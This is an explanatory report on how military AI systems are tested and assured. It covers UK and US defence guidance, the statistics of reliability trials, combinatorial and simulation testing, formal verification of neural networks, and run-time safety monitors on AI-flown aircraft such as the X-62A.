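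The ministry also allows teams some flexibility. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply, and they may tailor requirements that do not suit their system. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, reviewed the directive's requirements and were still examining the practical challenges of implementing them. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

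The ministry has a separate guide for companies. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the guide treats assurance as a cycle of review and says suppliers should provide a data card and a system card as well as the usual "model card", which summarises a model's design and test scores. The system card records the risks and surroundings of the whole system.

### Comparing the frameworks on robustness

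None of these published frameworks sets a required figure for robustness. The American announcement lists "system resilience" as a topic within model testing, and the Indian framework includes robustness in the title of a principle. Both leave the programme to decide what to measure.

JSP 936 comes closest to setting a test. It defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and respond appropriately. Teams must define the right response to any such inputs they can reasonably expect, and demonstrate that the system produces it. The drone's envelope covers daylight, for instance, but a flight may overrun into dusk. Its team might decide that below a certain light level the drone should stop raising alerts and warn the operator. Testers could then fly 50 sorties into the dusk and count the warnings. If the drone gave 46, JSP 936 would not determine whether that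 was enough. The UK Ministry of Defence declined to provide a scale of dependability, and leaves the people who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

A team could also pass by listing only the easy cases. Dusk is obvious, but smoke from a burning vehicle or mud on the lens may not occur to an engineer who has never been near a front line. The AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice 23*, a discussion card produced with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, points out that the general uncertainties of a conflict are clear even when the details are not. Teams could therefore agree on a list of general conditions, such as poor light, obstruction and damage, and test at least one example of each.

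Another card, the AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice 22*, refers teams setting reliability targets to a library of use cases in Part 2 of JSP 936. The public cannot see Part 2, as the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources 2* notes, and a company has to request access through its contacts at the ministry or Dstl. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Part 2's advice on targets is demanding.

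A common number would be hard to choose, partly because "robust" also has an everyday meaning, that performance holds up when conditions get worse. For example, two companies might offer drones with the following recall.

| | Clear air | Haze | Share of recall kept in haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| Drone B | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A rule that every system must keep at least 85 per cent of its performance in bad conditions would reject drone A and accept drone B, although A finds more trucks in both good and bad conditions. Setting a minimum recall in haze, like the 75 per cent in the drone's requirement, would lead to the better choice. But that figure comes from one brigade's mission and would not apply to a language model that sorts personnel files.

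Existing practice can sometimes supply the number. Where AI replaces a current method and the old performance targets are still acceptable, JSP 936 suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The problem with "globally" is that an overall comparison can miss weaknesses in particular conditions. It would pass the drone from the earlier trial, which beat the average analyst overall but did worse in haze.

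A common procedure looks more achievable than a common pass mark for all military AI. Every programme could report its results separately for each condition in the system's operating envelope, list the most likely inputs from outside that envelope, and state how the system responded to each. Officials could then compare two drones without first agreeing on a pass mark. Allies who share systems would also benefit from these reports.

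Allies don't currently use the same terms in the same way. The American announcement uses "system resilience" for a property of the model, while in Britain resilience means managing and recovering from failure. A British officer who wants to use an American model must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and a test report that calls the model resilient may not show that it does. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 in November 2024. That standard might give members a common basis for judging this.

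### How far the Pentagon has carried out its guidance

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI set out 64 lines of effort, including the tools and processes needed to apply its ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides the guidance and policies, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work and supply the staff. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that appointing a responsible-AI lead in each of these organisations was one of the first tasks finished.

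GAO's October 2026 report found that CDAO had supported the work since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. The office runs a forum where the services can discuss and resolve responsible-AI issues. GAO recommended that CDAO define the members' roles and responsibilities and how often the forum meets, basic matters that were still unsettled four years into the plan. It also recommended addressing the shortage of people with the right skills.

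That shortage does more harm when the common criteria are mostly headings. A programme given the word "resilience" instead of a finished robustness test needs people who can not only run a test but also work out what resilience means for a drone, choose the conditions, set the threshold and defend it to the company.

The department has been slow to work out how many people are in its AI workforce. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that it set a timeline for fully defining and identifying that workforce. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no update, and the recommendation remained open. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

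The organisation and the guidance have both since changed. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The move may help bring the four frameworks into ordinary use because the under secretary also oversees developmental testing, but CDAO loses its direct access to the department's leadership.

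The January 2026 strategy made "model objectivity" a main criterion in procurement. Under the strategy, according to GAO, responsible AI now also means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contract officers can check this by reading a supplier's terms, without testing the model. The strategy also calls for metrics for how much a new AI capability contributes to the mission. For the drone, this could be the number of enemy trucks the brigade stops because of its alerts, which testers could measure only with real operators and an opposing force.

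## How many trials it takes to show that a threshold is met

In its range trial, the drone found 186 of 200 trucks, or 93 per cent, against a threshold of 90 per cent. A drone's true detection rate is the share of trucks it would find over an unlimited number of trials in the same conditions. A drone with a true rate of 89 per cent might have scored the same with a little luck. Testers can't rule out luck, but they can run enough trials that a drone below the threshold would rarely pass. "Rarely" conventionally means at most 5 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence.

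The simplest test allows no misses. If *p* is the true success rate and the trials are independent, the chance of two successes in a row is *p* × *p*, and the chance of *n* in a row is *p*^*n*. Testers choose *n* so that a drone which only just reaches the threshold would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

The inequality reverses because ln(*p*) is negative. For a threshold of 90 per cent the formula gives 28.4, so the testers need 29 trials.

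| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 |
| 95 per cent | 59 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |
| 99.9999 per cent (one failure in a million) | about 3 million |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The drone's limit on false alarms is 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles, so the 99.9 per cent row applies, and the testers would have to show it 2,995 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. At one trial a minute, three million trials would take nearly six years of continuous testing.

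The 95 per cent describes the test, and people often misread it as the probability that this drone is good enough. If companies submitted 100 drones that all fell just short of 90 per cent, about five would pass.

### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest trials but rejects many good systems. A drone with a true rate of 95 per cent, the objective in its specification, would find 29 trucks in a row only 23 per cent of the time. Allowing some misses means that fewer good systems are rejected, but it requires more trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of at most *c* misses in *n* trials is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)^*i* *p*^(*n* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *c*. For a given *c*, testers choose the smallest *n* that brings this sum to 0.05 or less when *p* is 0.9.

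| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show 90 per cent | Chance that a drone with a true rate of 95 per cent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

Higher thresholds cost more. With five misses allowed, testers need 208 trials to demonstrate 95 per cent and 1,049 to demonstrate 99 per cent.

The range trial fell slightly short of this standard, because the drone found 186 of the 200 trucks and needed to find 188. A drone with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would find 186 or more in about 9 per cent of such trials.

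It isn't always clear from a test plan how strong its evidence will be. The US Air Force Academy's *Statistical Test Planning for the F-47 ANS*, course material built around a fighter's navigation system, includes a requirement for handling false satellite signals. To pass, the system must meet its limits, including detection within five seconds, in at least 27 of 30 trials. According to the course, this effectively requires a reliability of 90 to 95 per cent. A system that reliable will usually pass, but one with a true rate of 85 per cent also has about a one-in-three chance of passing. A score of exactly 27 gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is above about 76 per cent.

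Setting minimum values for separate conditions quickly increases the number of trials needed. The drone must find at least 75 per cent of military vehicles in each of four conditions: open ground, woodland edge, haze and camouflage nets. Eleven trials without a miss would demonstrate 75 per cent in one condition, so 44 without a miss would demonstrate it in all four. But a drone that found 90 per cent of vehicles in every condition would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing that test. Running 60 trials in each condition, and allowing up to nine misses in each, would raise its chance of passing all four to 74 per cent but would require 240 trials.

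Testers can avoid some of these trials. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes several methods in its *Test Science Research Document Library*, including sequential testing, in which the results so far determine how many more trials to run. If the plan is 103 trials with five misses allowed, the testers can stop at the sixth miss, which a drone with a true success rate of 80 per cent would reach after 30 trials on average. Medlin, Pagán-Rivera and colleagues (2022) note that sequential analysis originated in ballistics testing for the Department of Defense, which now underuses it. The testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

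Testers can also count earlier evidence. If 15 faultless flights in developmental testing were fully relevant, 14 more would complete the set of 29. Testers can use Bayesian statistics to give the earlier flights partial weight, and Medlin (2023) found that planning reliability tests this way made smaller tests possible. But the earlier flights may have used an older model or easier conditions, and then the test is smaller only because it counts evidence about a different system or different conditions.

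### Spreading trials over conditions

Twenty-nine flights over the same truck on the same morning would meet the required number of trials, but the brigade would learn very little from them. Testers also have to decide which conditions to combine, and the branch of statistics that helps them is called design of experiments. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) defines a factor as a variable that may affect the result, and its levels as the values the testers use. Haze, for example, could be a factor with the levels none, light and thick.

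Testers who start from an easy case and change one factor at a time can miss the worst problems. Suppose the drone finds 96 per cent of trucks on open ground in clear air, 92 per cent on open ground in haze, and 88 per cent under trees in clear air. Adding the two drops, a tester would expect about 84 per cent under trees in haze. The real figure might be 55 per cent, because haze removes the contrast the model uses to pick out a truck among branches. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testers can find it only by varying both factors together.

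Varying factors together also takes fewer flights. With three factors at two levels each, eight flights cover every combination, and each factor has four flights at one level to compare with four at the other. Changing one factor at a time would take 16 flights to give the same comparisons. Eight flights are far too few to measure a detection rate, so the testers would repeat the pattern many times, but they would still need only half as many flights as if they changed one factor at a time.

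Analysts usually fit a statistical model to the results and use it to predict performance between the tested points. This step is weak when the system being tested is a learned model, because its performance can drop suddenly between those points. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) notes that the test design determines what testers can learn. A design meant to estimate average effects may be poor at finding a sudden drop.

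### Covering every pair

Five factors with three levels each give 3^5 = 243 combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number for a realistic autonomous system at billions to trillions.

Combinatorial testing has the more modest goal of including every pair of factor levels, or every triple, at least once. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair of factors has 9 pairs of levels, so there are 90 pairs of levels to cover. A single flight covers 10 of them, one for each pair of factors, and 11 flights are enough if they are chosen to repeat few pairs.

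| Flight | Ground | Air | Light | Truck | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Clear | High sun | Cargo | Parked |
| 2 | Open | Light haze | Low sun | Launcher | Slow |
| 3 | Woodland edge | Clear | Low sun | Fuel | Fast |
| 4 | Village | Light haze | High sun | Fuel | Slow |
| 5 | Woodland edge | Thick haze | Low sun | Cargo | Slow |
| 6 | Woodland edge | Light haze | Overcast | Fuel | Parked |
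| 7 | Open | Thick haze | Overcast | Fuel | Fast |
| 8 | Village | Clear | Overcast | Launcher | Slow |
| 9 | Woodland edge | Thick haze | High sun | Launcher | Fast |
| 10 | Village | Light haze | Overcast | Cargo | Fast |
| 11 | Village | Thick haze | Low sun | Launcher | Parked |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs. The more factors there are, the more trials this method saves. O'Brien lists 18 factors for the documents that a language-model system might have to search, from file type to the use of footnotes. With only two levels each, they make 262,144 combinations, but eight documents with the right mix of features would cover every pair.

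Covering every triple of conditions takes more tests than covering every pair. The 11 flights include at most 110 of the 270 possible triples, so they could miss a fault that appears only with a launcher in a village in low sun, or only when the air is also clear. For five factors with two levels each, Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* gives a set of 11 tests that covers every triple, while testing all combinations would take 32.

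Combinatorial testing was developed for ordinary software, where a faulty combination normally fails every time. A learned detector may fail only some of the time. If the drone finds half the trucks in thick haze at a woodland edge, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the one in flight 5, and the testers may then record that pair of conditions as safe. Even a perfect score on 11 flights would support a detection rate of only 76 per cent, provided the flights were a fair sample of real use.

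Wiesbrock objects that the 11 flights in the combinatorial test set don't reflect how often each combination occurs. Missile launchers appear in four of the flights, although perhaps one truck in a hundred carries one. He argues that such a test set can't support a statement such as "90 per cent accurate" without information about those frequencies. He also argues that a single failure doesn't show that a learned model is defective, because some failures are inevitable and what matters is their rate.

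*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) replies to earlier critics of the method and defends measures of coverage for both training and test data. Testers need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can use the method even when the company keeps its model secret. Software testers normally check how much of a program's code their tests have run. According to NIST, the US standards institute, this measure does not apply to many AI components, so coverage of the inputs may be the only available way to judge whether a test was adequate.

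Coverage can also indicate that a model may perform worse in a new place. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compared a northern and a southern dataset. The northern set contained 98 per cent of the combinations in the southern one, but the southern set contained only 88 per cent of those in the northern one. Consistent with this difference, performance dropped when a model trained on the southern set was tested on the northern one. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI suggests a similar comparison between the interactions in a test dataset and those in the operational environment.

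Both sides have a point. Testers can use a random sample drawn in realistic proportions to estimate how often the drone will fail, and a covering set to look for the conditions in which it fails. They can do both if they keep the results separate, because adding the 11 flights to the random sample would give launchers and thick haze too much weight in the detection rate.

Boundary testing looks for the conditions where performance changes sharply. Suppose a drone finds 90 per cent of trucks with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and 40 per cent at 5 degrees. The testers run the next trials at 7 or 8 degrees, where they will learn more than at noon. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes software that automates this search by running a simulation, finding the conditions where the results vary most, and sampling those more densely. The brigade flying the drone can then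 restrict flights to sun angles at which it works. But a detection rate calculated from boundary trials would be much too low, because the testers chose them for their difficulty.

### Trials that repeat each other

All the numbers so far hold only if each trial is independent of the others, and this condition is easy to break with video. If the drone films 20 trucks for 10 seconds each at 30 frames a second, the company has 6,000 images and may report a very precise detection rate. But a model that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

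Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. If there are *N* images in all, *m* images of each truck, and a correlation *ρ* between the results for any two images of the same truck, then

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 images provide as much evidence as 194 independent ones. With 0.5 they provide as much as 40, and with 0.9 as much as 22. Forty independent trials are too few to demonstrate a 95 per cent success rate, even if the drone never misses.

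The US Air Force Academy's course material works through the equivalent problem for navigation errors. A 15-minute run that records the error ten times a second produces 9,000 measurements, but they are not independent because errors persist, with a correlation time of about 15 seconds. The effective sample size is the length of the run divided by twice the correlation time, so this run gives 900 / 30 = 30 independent measurements. The exercise requires 300, so students must plan a 150-minute run. Recording faster would not help, because the effective sample size in this formula does not depend on the recording rate.

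For the drone, the simplest remedy is to count each truck once. Even then, 29 trucks in one convoy are seen in the same haze and sunlight and on the same road, so whatever hides one truck may hide them all. Ten trucks on each of six days provide better evidence than 60 trucks in one afternoon, although they cost much more to arrange.

### Systems and conditions that change

The calculation also holds only if every trial tests the same system, but developers like to fix faults as testing reveals them. Suppose the company updates the model four times during a series of 60 flights, so that each of the five versions flies 12 times, with no misses. Sixty successes would normally demonstrate 95 per cent, but only the last version will go to the brigade, and its 12 flights demonstrate 78 per cent. The earlier flights count only if the testers can show that the updates did not make the system worse.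 O'Brien therefore recommends holding the system fixed during each test and repeating the test after an update.

Some systems keep learning in use, and the autonomy guidebook warns that a test result for such a system describes it only as it was when tested. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may later avoid good ground as a result. The 2024 manual requires test plans to state when and how often models are trained, including during the test.

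The remaining assumption is that test conditions resemble those in use. If 5 per cent of enemy trucks drive at dusk and the drone misses all of them, a daytime test could produce a perfect score even after a million trials. More trials make the estimate more precise, but they do not correct a bias in the choice of conditions. If testers know how often each condition occurs in use, they can reweight existing results to match, as Wiesbrock suggests, but only for conditions they tested at least a few times.

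Random sampling from real operations is the best protection, but it can miss rare conditions. A condition that makes up 1 per cent of real use will be absent from 55 per cent of random samples of 59 trials. This is another reason to add a covering set to the random sample, at least for conditions that somebody has thought of.

### What simulation adds

Nobody can fly three million sorties, so testers use simulation. A computer can run the drone's software against thousands of artificial scenes a day, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a mass attack on the unit that operates it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes simulation as particularly valuable for finding rare combinations that live tests would never reach. The autonomy guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

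Miller and Duffy (2024), at IDA, were dissatisfied with the existing guidance on how many runs to make of a simulation that ends in success or failure. They recommend choosing the number by the margin of error the analyst will accept. Under the usual formula, and in the worst case of a 50 per cent success rate, 385 runs give a margin of plus or minus 5 percentage points, and 9,604 runs give plus or minus 1 point.

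The margin of error on a simulated result covers only random variation within the simulation. A million simulated flights would measure a detection rate near 90 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point, but if the simulated trucks are slightly too easy to see, the true rate may be 80 per cent. Officials can easily mistake such precise results for accurate ones. The number of runs is therefore much less important than validation, which here means checking that the simulation represents reality well enough for its purpose.

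A simulator validated for another purpose may be unsuitable for a learned model. A pilot can train in a simulator with crude trees because the pilot still recognises them as trees. A hand-written detector that looks for long, warm objects needs a simulator that reproduces length and warmth accurately. A learned detector may depend on details that nobody specified, such as image grain, edge sharpness or traces of video compression. If the simulated trucks have cleaner edges than real ones, the drone may find them more easily, and an expert watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

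The AI guidebook warns particularly about this sensitivity and about timing. If images reach the model a fraction of a second earlier in the simulator than in the aircraft, the simulated system may behave differently. The guidebook recommends running the system's actual software on its intended processors, since any other approach may miss important failures. The government can do this only if it has bought the rights to the software and keeps people who can work with it.

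Validating a simulation requires live data, which are scarcest where simulation would be most useful. If testers have flown the drone only in clear air and light haze, they know little about the simulator's accuracy in thick smoke, even if it matched the results of those flights. The AI guidebook says that statistical methods can help when live data are few, but they cannot validate a simulation in regions with no live data, where the system's behaviour may change abruptly. The guidebook also suggests building simulations at several levels of detail and using the most detailed to check the simpler ones. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) similarly looks at how to combine evidence from sources that match reality to different degrees.

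In other IDA work, Metts and Miller (2023) developed a statistical test for comparing live and simulated results, and applied it to torpedoes using data from live trials and a Navy simulation facility. They fitted separate models to the live and simulated results, each predicting the chance of success from the conditions of the shot. The test checks whether the two models differ by more than chance would explain. This is better than comparing overall success rates, which can agree even when the simulation overstates the chance of success in some conditions and understates it in others.

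A test of this kind can more easily show that a simulation is wrong than that it is right. If the drone finds 16 of 20 trucks in live trials and 900 of 1,000 in simulation, the gap is 10 percentage points, but a standard test could not rule out chance with so few live trials. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes around a hundred live trials, and testers often use simulation because they cannot afford that many.

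## Mathematical proofs and run-time monitors

A drone that finds every truck in 299 trials may still miss the next one, and no set of tests can cover every image its camera could produce. Engineers can gain more confidence through formal verification and run-time monitors. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model has some property for every input in a stated range. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that checks the system during operation and switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to break a limit.

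### A proof for a two-pixel camera

A proof needs a property that someone can write in logic. A common one is local robustness, which means that the model gives the same answer for a given input and every input within distance *e* of it.

Suppose a toy truck detector has a camera with only two pixels, whose brightnesses *x*₁ and *x*₂ run from 0 to 1. It calculates two intermediate values and then a score:

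*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5

The detector reports a truck if the score is above zero. For an image with brightnesses 0.6 and 0.4, *h*₁ is 1.0, *h*₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the detector reports a truck. Many real networks repeat the same two operations many times, taking weighted sums and replacing negative numbers with zero.

Testers can't check whether the system still behaves the same way on every image that could result from noise changing each pixel by up to 0.05. They can instead calculate the range each value could take, a method called interval bounds.

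1. *x*₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and *x*₂ between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. *h*₁ therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *h*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. The score is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

The score never falls to zero, so the detector reports a truck for every image in the range. The proof gets harder as the range widens.

| Distance *e* | Lowest score according to interval bounds | True lowest score | Result |
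|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Proved |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | True, but not proved |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | False |

At a distance of 0.1, the property is true but interval bounds fail to prove it. They combine the lowest *h*₁, which requires a dark first pixel, with the highest *h*₂, which requires a bright one, although no image has both. One remedy is to cut the range of *x*₁ into four equal slices and repeat the calculation in each, which raises the lowest score to 0.05 in every slice. Another is to keep the formulas instead of the ranges. Neither sum goes below zero here, so the score simplifies to 2*x*₂ − 0.5, which is never less than 0.1.

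No proof is possible at a distance of 0.2, because an image with brightnesses 0.6 and 0.2 scores −0.1. A counterexample like this is also useful because it gives the company a specific failure to fix.

### What verification programs can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in another 1,182, which left about 6 per cent unsettled. α,β-CROWN combines both remedies from the toy example, formulas and splitting. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108 problems.

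The programs can handle several kinds of property:

- Robustness: small changes to an image do not change its class.
- Output limits: if the sensor readings lie in these ranges, the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part lies in that range.
- Monotonicity: when a given input rises, the output never falls.
- Stability: a small controller brings a simulated quadcopter back to a steady state.

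Most of the networks are far smaller than a modern truck detector. One well-known set of 45 networks advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The vision transformers, a modern type of image model, have about 70,000 parameters and classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The object detector that most resembles the drone's takes images 52 pixels square, and its designers had to replace most of the original network with a much smaller one.

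A network's size is not very informative without the size of the permitted change. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. Another set of problems covers camera movement, which matters a great deal for a drone, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Even models trained to be easy to verify have much lower accuracy when only proven answers count. Ladner and colleagues describe a model that classified 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. The verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 66 per cent of the photographs when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A model trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57 per cent of the photographs and provably right on 35 per cent.

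Each of those proofs covers the images close to one photograph. The brigade's drone will encounter trucks that are not in any test set, so the 66 per cent is an estimate from a sample, like a detection rate.

Ordinary training makes proofs much harder. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found that interval bounds were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too loose for models trained without verification in mind, even though the models had only two layers. A buyer who wants proofs should therefore ask for them before the company trains the model.

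Proofs about language models are harder to obtain. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified which word-fragment GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, would produce next under tiny changes to its numerical input. At the largest change, it succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. The result is also weaker than a strict proof, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised until no wrong certificates remained in their samples.

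Verification programs can also be wrong. In the competition, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem because, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the model rounds its numbers. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each program to output a proof that others can check. Until then, a tester who needs to rely on a result could run two unrelated programs.

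### A monitor for an altitude floor

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time enforcement as a complement to testing where engineers can't completely verify a realistic learned system. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control between a high-performance learned controller and a simpler backup that engineers know to be safe.

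The Air Force already uses this idea to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying.

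Suppose an AI-flown aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres (the figures in this example are invented). If the monitor waited until the aircraft reached 1,000 metres before switching to the backup, a diving aircraft would drop below the limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that obey the limit now from states in which the backup can keep obeying it. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash.

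The backup in this example is a steady pull-up. If the aircraft is descending at *v* metres per second, the backup takes *t* seconds to respond and it then produces an upward acceleration *a*, then

height lost = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

With a delay of half a second, an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and a safety margin of 50 metres, the monitor has to switch at these heights:

| Rate of descent | Height lost | Switching height |
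|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (level flight) | 0 m | 1,050 m |
| 50 m/s | 88 m | 1,138 m |
| 100 m/s | 300 m | 1,350 m |
| 200 m/s | 1,100 m | 2,150 m |

A single switching height would have to be 2,150 metres to cover the steepest dive, so the aircraft could never fly level at 1,500 metres. A rule that depends on the rate of descent would let the aircraft use most of the airspace that a single height rules out, but it requires measuring that rate reliably. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

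The monitor still limits performance. A learned pilot that could pull up twice as hard as the backup, without the delay, would lose only 500 metres from the steepest dive. The monitor would still interrupt it 1,150 metres above the floor, because the calculation has to be based on what the backup can do. In a dogfight, the aircraft could lose its shot as a result. With a smaller margin, the monitor would interrupt fewer good manoeuvres, but there would be less room for error. The guarantee holds only while the aircraft behaves as the engineers' model predicts. If the aircraft were heavily loaded and the backup achieved only 16 metres per second squared, the steepest dive would end 200 metres below the floor.

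Switching can also be abrupt. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share grew from almost nothing to 100 per cent as the aircraft approached the edge of the region from which the turn was still safe. They tested this in September 2024 on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. A human pilot tried to break through both the altitude floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet.

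The system passed all 14 test points in five flights. However, in the test that limited the force on the pilot, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, which should have been impossible under the simplified model of the aircraft. The excess was harmless here, but it came from a mismatch between the model and the aircraft, and such mismatches can undermine a proof. The tests also involved a human pilot, and an AI might approach the limits in ways that a human would not.

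### Testing the monitor and the backup

A monitor has a practical advantage for AI that changes often. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever someone changes the main controller. But the monitor, the switch and the backup are new parts, and the guidebook lists what testers need to check about them. For the aircraft, the checks might be:

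- The monitor recognises danger in time, even when the altimeter reads too high.
- Control passes to the backup, and back again, without a dangerous jolt.
- The backup works from every state in which it may have to take over. The X-62A's backup turn assumed that the aircraft was upright, so a pilot who flew upside down would need a different one.
- The parts do not interact badly. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, the AI may dive again at once, and control may pass back and forth. One remedy is to keep the backup in charge until the aircraft has climbed well clear.
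- If the backup is a person, that person is alert and can react quickly enough.
- The computer has enough power and cooling to run everything together.

Testers should also count how often the backup takes over, because an AI that is overridden every minute may be safe but won't complete many missions.

The truck detector is a harder case because it has no simple fallback like a level turn. A monitor that stopped the alerts at dusk would leave the brigade with no alerts. If nobody has a simpler method that finds trucks adequately, a monitor can only show that the detector is failing.

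### Flight tests of AI-flown aircraft

The X-62A had a protective system long before it had an AI pilot. The system monitors more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that because of these "safety trips", no AI test had carried more risk than flying an F-16 normally.

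This protection let the Air Force try unproven software quickly. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that two different AI systems flew the aircraft less than two hours apart on 9 December 2022. Shephard Media's *US Air Force AI-powered F-16 training jet takes the skies* counted 12 flights totalling more than 17 hours in that first series. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

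The AI then flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 without an accident. The Air Current dates the flights to September 2023, while FlightGlobal dates them to April 2024. According to a press report reposted by the blog Journal of Daily Pages, officials said the AI had performed well in general but withheld its win-loss record on national security grounds. The public therefore knows very little about how well it fights.

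In those trials, people locked onto the targets while the AI flew the aircraft, but by April 2026 the AI was doing both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reported 27 intercepts of a crewed training jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Even if the AI never failed, 27 successes would demonstrate a success rate of only just under 90 per cent, and intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent.

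The Air Force has since extended AI flight beyond its single test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying a converted standard F-16, in which the pilot can take over with a switch. The programme's manager said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in real warfare and how far it could be trusted. More elaborate X-62A tests, with a new radar, are due in early 2027.

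### The limit of a written property

Proofs and monitors guarantee only the property that someone wrote down. Local robustness means that the detector's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, so if the detector mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military truck, a proof may establish that it will keep making that mistake. Likewise, an aircraft can stay above its altitude floor and still intercept the wrong aircraft.

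*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier monitors focused on protecting the vehicle, for example from collisions. The paper's monitor also checks whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints and avoid restricted areas after following a command. Engineers can state such conditions formally because the conditions involve positions and quantities that the system can measure.

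"Do not strike civilians" has no agreed formal statement of this kind. To prove that a model using camera images obeys this rule, someone would have to define which combinations of pixel values show civilians. An accurate definition would be the perfect detector the company is trying to build. No definition could work for some images, because a lorry full of soldiers and a lorry full of refugees may produce the same pixels from 1,500 metres.

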